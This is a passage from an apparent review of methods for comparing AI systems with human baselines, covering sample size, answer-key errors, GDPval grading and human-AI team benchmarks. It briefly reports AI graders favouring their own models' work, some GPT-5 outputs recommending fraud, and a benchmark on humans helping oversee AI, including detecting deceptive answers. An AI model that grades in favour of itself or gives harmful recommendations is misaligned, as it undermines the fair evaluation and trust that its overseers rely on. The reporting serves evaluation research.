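Two proposals from 2026 aim for a broader comparison. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) recommends testing a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, roughly a high-school diploma. People and AI systems would get the same instructions, examples, answer format and tools. The evaluator would report the percentage of people each system outperforms in each of ten areas, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition. A system above the median in all ten would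 match at least half the sample in each area. For a stricter test, the paper prefers the 99th percentile to the top score because the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to estimate.

Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, want to measure against everybody in the world. They give each question a level,

level = −log_B(p),

where p is the share of the world's population that would answer it correctly and B is a number calibrated for each ability. If B is 10, a question that 10% of people would get right is at level 1, and one that 1% would get right is at level 2. Suppose 40% of a group of students can answer a question, but only 5% of the world's population could. Its level is 0.4 by the students' results and 1.3 by the world's, so a model that answers it seems fairly ordinary in the first case and unusually capable in the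 second.

Nobody has tested a representative sample of the world's population. Romero and colleagues start from existing results, including the international school tests PISA and TIMSS, and ask a language model to estimate how everyone else would do, given differences in age, schooling, health and language. They checked the method by predicting a whole sample's results from those of a subgroup, and the best version had low errors. But everyone in these samples had taken the tests, so the check can't confirm the estimates for people who haven't.

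Burnell and colleagues' standard sets a higher bar for AI systems because it leaves out adults with less schooling. It also rests on direct measurement, which is a strong reason to prefer it where researchers can afford to test enough people. Romero and colleagues' method is cheaper and covers far more people, but it relies on an AI system for part of the human baseline used to judge AI. Both are more useful for describing general ability than for deciding who should read mammograms, since the people who do that work are specially trained.

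### How many people are enough?

Cowley and colleagues criticize well-known comparisons that reported little about the people in them. For SuperGLUE, a set of language tests on which models had passed the human score, they found little information about how many people took part, how researchers recruited them or how much their scores varied. Another study claimed that software had beaten people at classifying images after testing only one person. Romero and colleagues cite a 2025 review that found many samples that were small or made up of people who were easy to recruit. The review also found studies that gave people and models different questions or didn't measure uncertainty.

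A convenience sample can bias the comparison against either the people or the model. Students standing in for doctors will usually make the model look too good, while a researcher's expert colleagues may make it look too bad. Cowley and colleagues advise against using members of the research team because they have their own ideas about how to do the task.

Testing more cases can't make up for testing too few people. If P people all judge the same C cases, the variance of their average accuracy is roughly

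a/P + b/C + c/(P × C),

where a measures how much people differ in skill, b how much cases differ in difficulty, and c the remaining luck. Suppose five doctors judge 200 cases and average 80%. If skill has a standard deviation of 8 points and difficulty one of 30 points, the standard error is 4.2 points. Doubling the number of cases reduces it only to 3.9, whereas doubling the number of doctors reduces it to 3.3. An evaluator who treated the 1,000 answers as independent would get 1.3, which is much too small. If the model judges the same cases, some of the uncertainty from case difficulty cancels out, because hard cases are often hard for both.

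Cowley and colleagues' intervals may have this problem. Their 95% interval for people on the easiest condition runs from 94.3% to 94.8%, about as narrow as tens of thousands of independent answers would give, but the answers came from 134 people on 200 trials. A wider interval would hardly matter for the new class, where people led by more than 30 points, but it would matter more on the easy trials with familiar classes, where the gap was only 1.9 points.

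Cost is the main reason for small samples. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* points out that having two people attempt each of 50 tasks lasting 32 hours would take 3,200 hours of specialist work, which it estimates would cost more than a million dollars. Two people per task would still be a very small sample.

Two people attempted each of the seven tasks in AppSci-Bench, with a flexible limit of four hours. They could use Claude Code, an AI coding assistant, with the model Claude Opus 4.8, so their scores count as human-with-AI results. Srivastava and colleagues compared these scores with the average of three attempts by Opus 4.8 alone.

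| Task | Lower human score | Higher human score | AI-alone, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking invoices | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.72 |
| Summarizing customer calls | 0.45 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Compliance review | 0.43 | 0.66 | 0.35 |
| Making slides | 0.43 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Airline customer service | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Answering questions from customer data | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Banking customer service | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.09 |

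The AI beats the lower human score on four tasks and ties on one, but it loses to the higher score on six. With two people per task, nobody can tell which score is closer to that of a typical professional. The overall averages, 0.58 for the people and 0.54 for the AI, are too close to rank them. The AI's average also includes only successful builds, so it overstates the performance an employer would get.

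One good attempt is enough to show that a person with an AI assistant can do a task well, as both people did with the invoices, but a sample this small is a weaker guide to typical performance. The study also can't show how well people would have done without the assistant. It does offer a possible explanation for the AI's weaker results. A simulated customer revealed some requirements only when asked, and the people uncovered 83% of them, compared with 65% for the best model. A larger study could test whether asking better questions would close the gap in results.

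### What a report should disclose

Readers can see many of these problems only if the evaluator describes the human test in detail. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of whether AI models have knowledge that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. If the people chosen for these tests score artificially low, a model can seem more dangerous than it is. The standard has two levels for human baselines.

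| Subject | Minimum | Also needed for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| The people | Number and qualifications | How developers recruited them, and any likely bias in the sample |
| Their results | Summary statistics, such as the average | Uncertainty, the reason for choosing those statistics, and any important differences from the model's test |
| Test conditions | Time allowed, and resources such as internet access | How developers motivated people, how long they actually spent, and any problems during the test |

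A developer who tests no people has to explain why, for example because the test would be illegal or too expensive, or because earlier models had already far outperformed experts. The developer then has to offer another comparison, such as a threshold set by a panel of experts or, for less advanced models, the score of a stronger model. McCaslin and colleagues warn that comparing models only with one another could hide a dangerous level of ability, because each new model would seem only slightly more capable than the last.

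STREAM grades the report, not the test itself, so a developer could get full credit for accurately describing a poor sample, but readers could then see the weakness. Its criteria also cover the model's prompts, tools, computing limits and method of choosing among several answers, which readers can compare with the conditions the people had. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three leading developers' reports from spring 2025, before the standard existed, and found noticeable gaps in what they disclosed relative to STREAM's criteria.

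## Who decides the right answer?

A well-matched test can still rank people and models wrongly if its answer key is wrong. Evaluators call the answer key a reference standard, or ground truth, and it often consists of other people's judgments. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools* gives the example of hiring software that learns from candidates labeled as good or not good. Those labels are somebody's opinion, because no test can settle whether a candidate is good.

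| Reference standard | Example | Main weakness | Side it tends to harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later event | A defendant misses court | It takes time, and the decision itself may change it | Either |
| Definitive test | A biopsy finds cancer | Often only suspicious cases get one | The model, if doctors chose whom to test |
| Panel's majority vote | Two of three radiologists see pneumonia | Members can share a mistake | Outside experts, and a model better than the panel |
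| Single expert | One radiologist outlines a tumor | Nobody corrects that person's errors | Anyone who works differently from that expert |
| Graders of finished work | Accountants compare two reports | Presentation may sway them | Whoever's style the graders like less |

An answer key can record the right kind of outcome for every case and still be wrong about some of them. Earlier sections covered two other problems: keys that record the wrong kind of outcome, and outcomes that are missing because of a human decision.

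### What a wrong key does to the scores

Suppose a test has 1,000 yes-or-no cases and the key is wrong in 10% of them. Someone who is always right will match the key on 900 cases and score 90%. More generally, if a decision-maker's true accuracy is a, the key's error rate is e, and the two make their errors independently, the expected score is

a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e.

The second term accounts for wrong answers that are marked correct because the key is wrong too. With e at 0.1, a person who is right 95% of the time scores 86%, and a model that is right 85% of the time scores 78%. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 8, but the person still scores higher.

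The order can change if the model has learned the key's errors, for example because the same experts labeled its training data.

| | Person | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers where the key is right (900 cases) | 900 | 870 |
| Correct answers where the key is wrong (100 cases) | 100 | 40 |
| True accuracy | 100% | 91% |
| Answers that match the key | 900 | 930 |
| Score | 90% | 93% |

The model repeats 60 of the answer key's errors and makes 30 of its own on cases the key got right. Any model that repeats more of the key's errors than it makes on those other cases will outscore a person who never makes a mistake.

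Even independent errors in the answer key can reverse a ranking if the evaluator weighs misses and false alarms differently. In the running example, 100 of 1,000 patients are ill. If the key is wrong about 10% of the ill patients and 10% of the healthy ones, it lists 180 patients as ill, and half of them are healthy. A perfect doctor would therefore have a measured sensitivity of 50%. If the evaluator gives 10 penalty points for a miss and 1 for a false alarm, the doctor's 90 apparent misses and 10 apparent false alarms add up to 910 points. Flagging all 1,000 patients would produce 820 apparent false alarms and no misses, for a total of 820 points, so the evaluator would rank it above perfect diagnosis.

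### Whose conventions are in the key?

A panel's majority vote corrects some individual mistakes. If three readers are each right 80% of the time and make their errors independently, the majority is right 89.6% of the time. Radiologists who trained together are likely to misread some of the same scans, so voting will usually improve a real panel's accuracy by less.

Evaluators sometimes mark readers against the majority vote of a panel that includes those readers. In this example, a panel member matches the majority 84% of the time, because the member is outvoted only when both colleagues disagree. An equally good reader from outside the panel matches it 74% of the time. A model with a true accuracy of 85% would score about 78%, so it would appear worse than the panel members even though it is more accurate. Evaluators can avoid this by using a separate panel, or by marking each member against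 the others and marking the model against those same smaller panels.

Labelers also have conventions, such as where to draw the edge of a tumor. A model trained on a panel's labels learns them, while an expert from another hospital is marked down for following different ones. Something similar happened with ImageNet, a collection of photographs that developers used throughout the 2010s to compare image-recognition models. Each test photograph had a single accepted label, even if it showed several objects. For *Are We Done with ImageNet?* (2020), Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues relabeled the test photographs, allowing more than one correct answer. Recent models' gains were substantially smaller on the new labels, which suggests that some of their apparent progress came from learning quirks of the old ones.

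An imperfect answer key also limits the score of a model that is better than its labelers. Suppose the key is wrong on 30 of 1,000 questions and the model answers those 30 correctly. If the model makes 270 real mistakes on the other questions, errors in the key account for 10% of its apparent mistakes. If it improves until it makes only 20, they account for 60%. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) argues that as models master the easier questions, only the hardest ones still distinguish between them, and that few experts can write such questions. Experts' answers to those questions are also the hardest to check.

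Some evaluators drop the cases on which the experts disagreed. That makes the answer key more reliable but removes many of the cases where judgment matters. For example, if the panel disagreed on 200 of 1,000 cases, the evaluation would cover only the other 800, even if later tests established the right answers for the 200.

| | Specialist | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the 800 agreed cases | 95% | 97% |
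| Accuracy on the 200 disputed cases | 80% | 60% |
| Accuracy on all cases | 92% | 89.6% |

Without the disputed cases, the model scores two points higher than the person. If the model were better than the person on difficult cases, dropping them would put the model at a disadvantage instead.

### Five tools in one hospital

In *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021) followed the radiology department of a large US hospital for 11 months while its managers, most of them practicing radiologists, evaluated five AI tools. The tools had impressive published results. One estimated a child's skeletal age from a hand X-ray, and its reported accuracy was 0.989, counting an estimate as correct if it was within 12 months of the experts' answer. Another looked for cancer in mammograms and had an AUC of 0.93, which was 0.11 higher than the radiologists'. In the hospital's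 own pilot studies, none of the five met the managers' expectations.

The hospital had also written new answer keys.

| Tool | Developers' key | Hospital's key |
|---|---|---|
| Brain tumor outlines | One of four experts, with corrections by a neuroradiologist | One senior neuroradiologist |
| Bone age | Average of three pediatric radiologists | Average of two pediatric radiologists |
| Chest X-rays | Diagnoses by four radiologists | Consensus of two senior chest radiologists |
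| Mammograms | Biopsy within 120 days | Mostly one radiologist's judgment |
| Breast ultrasound | Biopsy, or a doctor's diagnosis after a year | Mostly one radiologist's judgment, with biopsy or three-month follow-up for some cases |

For the two breast tools, the hospital's answer key was probably less accurate than the developers'. A tool that correctly predicts a biopsy result is marked wrong whenever the radiologist who wrote the key got that case wrong. The pilots are therefore weak evidence that these tools diagnose badly. One manager said that the mammogram tool was wrong in many cases and the radiologist was wrong in many others.

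The two answer keys also used different conventions. For the chest tool, which moves urgent X-rays up the queue, the managers reclassified an enlarged heart from abnormal to normal. Unless someone makes the same change to a tool's output, the tool will lose a mark for every such patient. Doctors can judge bone age by more than one reference atlas, and the managers wondered whether the bone-age tool had learned a different standard from theirs.

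Lebovitz and colleagues also found that radiologists labeling mammograms saw only the current image, so that they would have the same information as the software. According to the study, the profession considers it malpractice to ignore a patient's earlier images. An answer key made this way will contain errors that the same radiologists would avoid at work, and a radiologist who uses the full record and gets those cases right will be marked wrong.

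The hospital went ahead with three of the tools anyway. The managers thought their existing method of measuring brain tumors was so poor that even a flawed tool might improve on it, and they saw similar promise in the bone-age tool. The chest tool only reordered the queue, so they could tolerate some false alarms. They couldn't decide about the breast tools. Five tools in one department can't show how often published keys are unreliable. But the managers had trouble finding out who had labeled the bone-age data, and *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review of about 100 critiques, reports that the origins of test data are often hard to trace.

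### When experts compare finished work

A sales presentation or a legal memo has no answer key, so OpenAI's GDPval test has experts compare a model's work with a professional's. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, written by professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. A task takes an expert about seven hours on average. The published results cover 220 of the tasks. Each model attempted each task three times, and three graders from the same occupation judged each attempt. Graders see the request, any reference files and the unlabeled pieces of work, then rank the work. Each comparison takes more than an hour.

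Of the seven models that Patwardhan and colleagues tested, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, winning or tying 47.6% of its comparisons. In April 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5 and 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7. OpenAI's later announcements don't update these figures. *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports relative ratings, on the Elo scale used in chess, for a variant called GDPval-AA v2, but doesn't give the share of wins or ties against professionals. The results for *GPT-6 Astra* don't include GDPval.

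Counting ties as successes favors the model. If a model wins 35 of 100 comparisons, ties 30 and loses 35, it is level with the professionals, but each side's wins and ties add up to 65%. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, notes that the GDPval leaderboard also reports a win rate without ties. Some conclusions hold however ties are counted. The professionals beat Claude Opus 4.1 in 52.4% of comparisons, so they were ahead regardless of how many of the rest were ties. GPT-5.5 lost 15.1%, so it was ahead unless about 70% or more of its comparisons were ties.

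Two experts judging the same comparison agreed only 71% of the time, with half credit when just one of them called it a tie. Picking winners at random would give 50% agreement. If there are no ties, one piece of work is always truly better, and each expert independently picks it with the same probability, then 71% agreement means each expert is right about 82% of the time. A model that was truly better on 40% of tasks would score about 44%, and one that was truly better on 90% would score about 76%. Grading errors pull every score toward 50%, which raises the score of whichever side is behind. In the original study that was the models, but it is now more likely to be the professionals.

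### Could style sway the graders?

OpenAI removed model names from the files but did not change their style or content. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that graders may have recognized some models anyway. OpenAI's models used many em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. Recognizing a model could lower its score if the grader dislikes AI or raise it if the grader is impressed by it. To measure this effect, an evaluator could ask graders to guess which work came from a model, then compare the results of those who guessed correctly with the rest.

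Some evidence suggests that presentation affects win rates. OpenAI prompted GPT-5 to check its layouts, avoid unusual characters and cut excess words. The share of slide presentations with egregious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%, and the model's win rate rose by 5 percentage points. But the same prompt also included an instruction to check that the work was correct, so better presentation may explain only part of the gain. The test also doesn't isolate the effect of length.

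Results also vary by file type. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.1 won 14% of comparisons on plain text, 46% on PDFs and 48% on PowerPoint files. The graders may have favored attractive formatting, but Patwardhan and colleagues caution that plain-text tasks tend to come from different occupations, so differences in the tasks may explain the gap.

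Graders who prefer good formatting aren't always biased, because a client who orders slides wants them to look good. The preference becomes unfair when the graders' taste differs from the client's, or when they miss a wrong figure because the report looks elegant. To measure the effect of formatting, an evaluator could put both pieces of work into the same template, have new graders compare them, and see whether the win rate changes. The evaluator could test the effect of length the same way, by having an editor cut the longer piece to the length of the shorter one without removing substance.

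Other features of GDPval favor one side more predictably. The professional who wrote each request also supplied the human work, which favors the human because they knew exactly what the request meant. The requests are also unusually complete, which favors the model. GPT-5 did worse when OpenAI cut them to 42% of their length on average, leaving out details such as where to find data.

The win rate also counts a narrow loss the same as a catastrophic one. Experts who reviewed GPT-5's losses rated about 29% of them bad or catastrophic, including about 3% that were catastrophic, such as a wrong diagnosis or a recommendation to commit fraud. An employer might reject a model for those few cases even if it won most of the others.

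### AI graders

Because expert grading is slow and expensive, OpenAI also built an AI grader based on GPT-5. It agreed with the experts 66% of the time, not far below the 71% rate at which the experts agreed with one another. It agreed with them less often when grading work by OpenAI's more capable models, which Patwardhan and colleagues link to earlier evidence that models favor their own responses.

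That is weak evidence of favoritism, because the experts also agreed less with one another about stronger models. An agreement rate also doesn't show who benefits from the disagreements. Suppose the AI grader and the experts disagree on 34 of 100 comparisons. If the AI grader prefers the model's work in 17 of them and the professional's in the other 17, the model's win rate is the same under both sets of grades. If the split is 30 to 4 in the model's favor, its win rate is 26 points higher under the AI grader. The useful figure is the difference between the AI grader's win rate and the experts' win rate on the same work, reported separately for each developer's models.

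*Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a study of the economic value AI produces per unit of energy, relied on an AI grader for its main results. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite compared models' work on GDPval tasks with professionals' work, and the researchers balanced the order in which the two appeared. In a check against human experts, the grader matched their judgment in 23 of 32 comparisons, or 72%. With so few comparisons, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 84%. Three AI graders agreed with one another 72–77% of the time, but this doesn't rule out a shared bias toward AI writing.

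*AI–AI Bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025) tested for such a preference more directly. Language models chose between products, academic papers and films, each described by either a person or a language model, and tended to choose those described by a language model. The effect may differ in size when a model grades a day's professional work instead of choosing from descriptions. But the result is a good reason not to let an AI grader alone decide a contest between people and AI.

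### Repairing the key

The most direct remedy is independent adjudication. New experts who didn't write the key, and who don't know which answer came from whom, review the doubtful cases with more evidence than the contestants had. The choice of cases matters as much as the choice of experts. It is tempting to review only the model's apparent mistakes, but in the example with 1,000 cases, that gives the wrong result:

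| Cases reviewed | Key errors corrected | Person's score | Model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 90% | 93% |
| Where the model differs from the key | 40 | 94% | 97% |
| Where either side differs from the key | 100 | 100% | 91% |

The second row credits the model for the 40 cases where it was right and the key was wrong, but doesn't correct the 60 errors it shares with the key. GDPval shows how large the effect could be. When new experts reviewed GPT-5's losses, 23% of their ratings favored the model's work. OpenAI used the review only to study failures. If an evaluator used such ratings to change the results, a model with 60 losses in 100 comparisons would gain about 14 wins, even though nobody had reviewed the 40 it didn't lose. Adjudicators should also see a random sample of cases where the person, the model and the key all agree, since all three can be wrong.

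Later outcomes can reveal errors that every expert shares. They are slow to arrive, and one of the managers in Lebovitz and colleagues' study said that finding missed breast cancers takes at least a year. An evaluator can follow up a random sample of cases and use it to estimate the key's error rate. If the errors are independent, the earlier formula can be turned around:

true accuracy = (score − e) ÷ (1 − 2e).

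If the answer key is wrong 10% of the time, a score of 82% implies a true accuracy of 90%. By the same calculation, the model that scored 93% would have a true accuracy of 104%, which is impossible. A result above 100% by more than chance could explain is a sign that the model and the key share errors.

When no outcome will show which answer was right, the evaluator can score each answer by the share of experts who chose it. If 7 of 10 experts on a panel would operate and 3 would wait, a majority answer key gives full marks for operating and none for waiting, while a key that records the split gives 0.7 and 0.3. Experts outside the panel who hold a reasonable minority view then lose fewer marks, and the disputed cases stay in the test. But the minority may be right, and this key still gives them less credit than the majority.

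Evaluators should also report how well the experts agree with one another, using the same cases and measure as for the model. Two readers who are each right 80% of the time, with independent errors, agree on 68% of cases, while a perfect reader would agree with each of them on 80%. A model that agrees with experts more often than they agree among themselves may therefore be better than they are, or it may have learned their shared mistakes. Evaluators need evidence from outside the panel, such as a later outcome, to distinguish between these explanations.

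## What should a human-AI team have to beat?

A person who improves with an AI's advice may still do worse than the AI alone. Whether that counts as a success depends on the baseline the human-AI team has to beat, and evaluators can choose from at least four.

| Bar | Choice it suits |
|---|---|
| Human-alone | A person has to make the decision, and an employer is considering giving them an AI |
| AI-alone | Software makes the decision, and an employer is considering adding a person to review it |
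| The better of the two on average | An employer is free to use the person, the AI or both |
| The better of the two on every case | Nobody can choose this in advance, but it shows what a perfect way of picking between them would gain |

The Dane County trial directly tested human-with-AI only against human-alone.

Being better on average does not mean being better on every case. Suppose there are only two cases, and a loss of 0 means a perfect answer.

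| | Case 1 | Case 2 | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Model | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Team | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Better answer on each case | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The team performs better on average than either the person or the model alone. But on each case, either the person or the model had a perfect answer, and the team gave a worse one.

Ferrario (2026), in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, defines a margin for each bar:

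margin over the better average = smaller of the two average losses − team's average loss = 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1

margin over the better answers = average of the smaller loss on each case − team's average loss = 0 − 0.4 = −0.4

The margin over the better answers is never larger than the margin over the better of the person and the model. On each case, the smaller loss is no greater than the person's or the model's, so the average of the smaller losses is no greater than either side's average. The two margins are equal only if one side does at least as well as the other on every case.

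Ferrario recommends the case-by-case bar for medical diagnosis and court decisions, where individual errors matter, and accepts the average where the real alternative is using one system for every case. The stricter bar requires hindsight. Ferrario proves that a team that always adopts either the person's answer or the model's can't beat it. Even a doctor who accepted every correct recommendation and rejected every wrong one would only tie. So a team's failure to clear this bar doesn't mean that the hospital had a better option. If some individual errors are especially harmful, it is simpler to weight them more heavily in the loss function.

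A team can beat the better of its two answers when the task is to estimate a quantity. If the true value is 100, the person's estimate is 90 and the model's estimate is 120, their average of 105 is closer than either. This is harder with probabilities. If the person's forecast is 60%, the model's forecast is 80% and the event happens, no forecast between the two can beat 80%. The team would have to go above 80%, which sometimes makes sense. If the base rate is 50% and the person and the model each reach 80% from independent evidence, their combined evidence supports about 94%.

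Even the bar based on averages can be slightly too high, because evaluators usually pick the better of the person and the model after seeing the results, and the winner was probably a little lucky. Suppose a person and a model are each right 75% of the time, and each judges 100 cases with independent errors. The higher of their two scores will average about 77.4%, so a team that was also right 75% of the time would seem to fall short by more than two points. Using separate cases to pick the better one removes this bias, which is largest when the two are about equally good.

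### How the same data support opposite conclusions

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, collected 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and people with AI. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (95% interval 0.53 to 0.74), but worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone by 0.23 standard deviations (0.07 to 0.39). Depending on which comparison they choose, someone could cite the same experiments to show that AI helps people or that people hold AI back.

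One set of experiments they describe shows how both can be true. Participants got advice from an AI that was 73% accurate on each task.

| Task | Person | AI | Person with AI | Gain over person | Gain over the better one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 points | −4 points |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 points | +9 points |

A company that wanted to remove fake hotel reviews would have done better to use the algorithm alone. An evaluator who measured only the gain over people working alone would miss this and call the hotel reviews the bigger success.

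The pooled results follow the same pattern. When the AI alone outperformed people alone, people with AI beat people alone by 0.74 standard deviations and fell short of the AI by 0.54. Roughly speaking, the advice closed a little more than half of the gap between people and the AI. When people alone outperformed the AI, people with AI beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

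That explanation may be right, but part of the pattern could come from how the bar is set. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. If that input raises people's performance by half a standard deviation, those who started ahead of the AI will clear the bar, and those who started more than half a standard deviation behind will miss it. The pattern would then appear even if everyone were equally good at judging when to trust the AI.

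Teams fell short by 0.27 on tasks where people chose from a fixed set of options, but came out ahead by 0.19 on tasks where they created something, such as text or images. The difference between the two types of task was statistically significant, but only 34 effect sizes came from creative tasks, so the gain there could be due to chance. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference. Tests for publication bias suggested that studies were more likely to be published if they found that AI helped people, so 0.64 may be too high. The same tests found no sign of bias in the shortfall.

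Later evidence has mostly repeated the overall result. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the shortfall in the 2024 analysis disappeared when only studies from 2022 and 2023 were included. But the 2026 analysis of generative AI by Vaccaro and colleagues, which used almost entirely different studies, found a shortfall again. That shortfall rests on 54 experiments, compared with 451 for the gain over humans alone, and it shrinks from 0.35 to 0.20 when eight outliers are removed. Teams did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of a task, but this result is exploratory because studies that divided the work may have differed in other ways. AI agents also did the searching and data extraction for the 2026 analysis, and the researchers' final checks covered only 30 papers at each stage.

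### Did the experiments give people a chance to learn?

A person can't learn when to overrule an AI without finding out who was right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reexamined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis and found that only 10 included any condition in which participants were told the correct answers. The typical study was a single session of about 30 cases with no practice.

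| Participants received | Effect sizes | Team compared with the better of the two (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations and correct answers | 24 | +0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |
| Explanations only | 148 | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |

Telling people the correct answers made little difference when there were no explanations. Berger and colleagues argue that explanations help mainly when people can check them against the correct answers. This is plausible, but 24 effect sizes is a small sample. None of the studies randomly assigned whether people received the answers, so some other feature of those studies could explain the difference.

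If they are right, many of the experiments were unfair to the team, because developers had trained the AI on cases with known answers and the people had seen no such cases. But an experiment that reveals the answer after every case could overstate how well the team would do at jobs such as setting bail, where people often never learn the answer. An evaluator should give participants about as much feedback as the job does.

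### A team that beat both

*AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports a human-AI team that did beat both the person alone and the AI alone. In a classroom game based on real sales of fashion products, 69 participants decided how much stock to order in each period, and a standard optimization formula recommended an order each time. Scores are profits as a share of what a player would earn by meeting all demand with no stock left over.

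| Who decided | Average score |
|---|---|
| Formula alone | 0.376 |
| Person who saw the formula's recommendation ("human-only") | 0.466 |
| Language model that saw it ("AI-only") | 0.482 |
| Person who saw both the formula's and the language model's recommendations | 0.534 |
| Language model that saw the formula's recommendation and occasional guidance from a person | 0.464 |

If we take the better of the "human-only" and "AI-only" scores for each product, the benchmark is 0.484. People who saw both recommendations beat it by about 10%. When the language model decided and people only gave guidance every four periods, the team scored no better than the "human-only" group, so the gain applies to the first way of working together and not to human-AI teams in general.

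The "human-only" group had the formula, so it wasn't working alone. This is the right comparison for a company whose buyers already use such a formula, because it isolates what the language model adds, but it can't show how well people would do unaided. The lack of an unaided group probably matters little to the main result. The "AI-only" score of 0.482 accounts for nearly all of the 0.484 bar, so a weaker human group would hardly have lowered it.

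An average like this can also mislead when people differ in skill. Suppose half the participants would score 0.4 alone, half would score 0.6, and the AI scores 0.5. If the weaker half copy the AI and the stronger half ignore it, the average score with AI is 0.55. This is higher than the AI's score and the participants' average alone, which are both 0.5, even though no participant beat both their own solo score and the AI's.

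Baek and colleagues therefore set a separate bar for each participant, the better of that person's own score and the AI's. The average gain over this bar was clearly positive for one product (0.048) and uncertain for the other two (−0.012 and 0.022). They also estimate that at least 30% to 60% of people, depending on the product, would beat their bar.

Nobody played the same game both with and without the language model, so the estimate compares two groups. If 70% of people have a personal bar of 0.5 or less, but only 30% score that low with the AI, then at least 40% beat their bar. The estimate is the largest such gap at any score. With about 20 people in each group, gaps of 10 or 20 percentage points can appear by chance, so the true minimum share of people who beat their bar is probably lower than estimated.

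### Choosing tasks that leave room for people

The choice of tasks can determine how much a person can add. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, tested people and models on checking AI systems' work, for example by spotting deceptive answers or unsafe plans. Their benchmark has 3,957 questions from eight datasets, and the human answer to each is the most common choice among three people. The table compares these answers with Claude Sonnet's.

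| Share of all questions | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People right | 49.8% | 12.7% |
| People wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% |

The people were right on 62.5% of questions and the model on 65.3%. Picking the right answer whenever either had it would give 78.0%, which is the case-by-case bar from the two-case example. No practical method came close to that on average. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and kinds of help for the people. Even counting only the best selection rule for each combination, the results averaged 0.3 points below the better of the people and the model.

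Shi and colleagues kept a dataset only if a screening model scored below 70% on it, because combining answers can gain little when one side is nearly perfect. The people corrected about 37% of Sonnet's errors. With the model at 65% accuracy, those corrections raise accuracy by up to 13 percentage points. If the model were 95% accurate and people still corrected 37% of its errors, the corrections would raise accuracy by less than 2 points.

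Suppose a company has ten kinds of checking to do, and a model is 95% accurate on six of them and 65% accurate on the other four. A benchmark of only those four would show a possible gain of 13 points from adding people, but the gain across all ten would be about 6. Selecting tasks this way makes sense for developing better ways to combine judgments, which is what Shi and colleagues wanted. Quoting the 12.7% as the amount people could add to AI oversight in general would be a mistake. A benchmark of only the tasks that people find hard would be unfair to people instead of the model.

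The study also suggests a baseline that the usual comparisons leave out, a second model paired with the first. On held-out questions, always choosing the better of the answers from Sonnet and Google's Gemini would give 74.9% accuracy. Always choosing the better of the people's answer and one model's would give 78.1% to 79.1%. The people therefore added something that a second model didn't, but three people cost far more than one extra answer from a model.

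### Should benchmarks test teams or AI alone?

Most AI benchmarks test models without people. Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *Position: AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, argue for more "centaur evaluations", in which a person and an AI solve tasks together. They expect such tests to steer developers toward AI that helps people instead of replacing them, and to measure qualities such as helpfulness directly.

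Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, add that current benchmarks mostly reward confident answers, while a good colleague also asks questions and admits doubt. They cite earlier research in which making an AI more accurate could worsen its human partner's results, because people struggled to predict when it would fail. They note that tests of whether an AI could help someone build a biological weapon already test a person with an AI. Testing the AI alone would greatly underestimate that danger.

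Kulveit and colleagues suggest a first benchmark that uses real software problems and compares four conditions: a person alone, an AI alone, the two working at the same time, and the two taking turns. Evaluators would record how many problems each solved, how long it took, and whether people were right to accept or reject the AI's suggestions. They would also test people without the AI before and after the collaboration to see whether it had improved their own skills.

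Recruiting people is slow and expensive, and results depend on who takes part, including how used they are to working with AI. Kulveit and colleagues would start with cheap tests of the AI alone, use simulated people to refine how a person and an AI work together, and save real participants for systems close to release. They concede that simulated people probably show less bias and fatigue than real ones.

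They also want to keep solo tests, and there are good reasons to. A driverless car has to be safe when nobody is ready to take over. A team's score also doesn't show who contributed what. If a person with an AI gets 90% of cases right, the person alone might also have got 90%, or the AI alone 95%.

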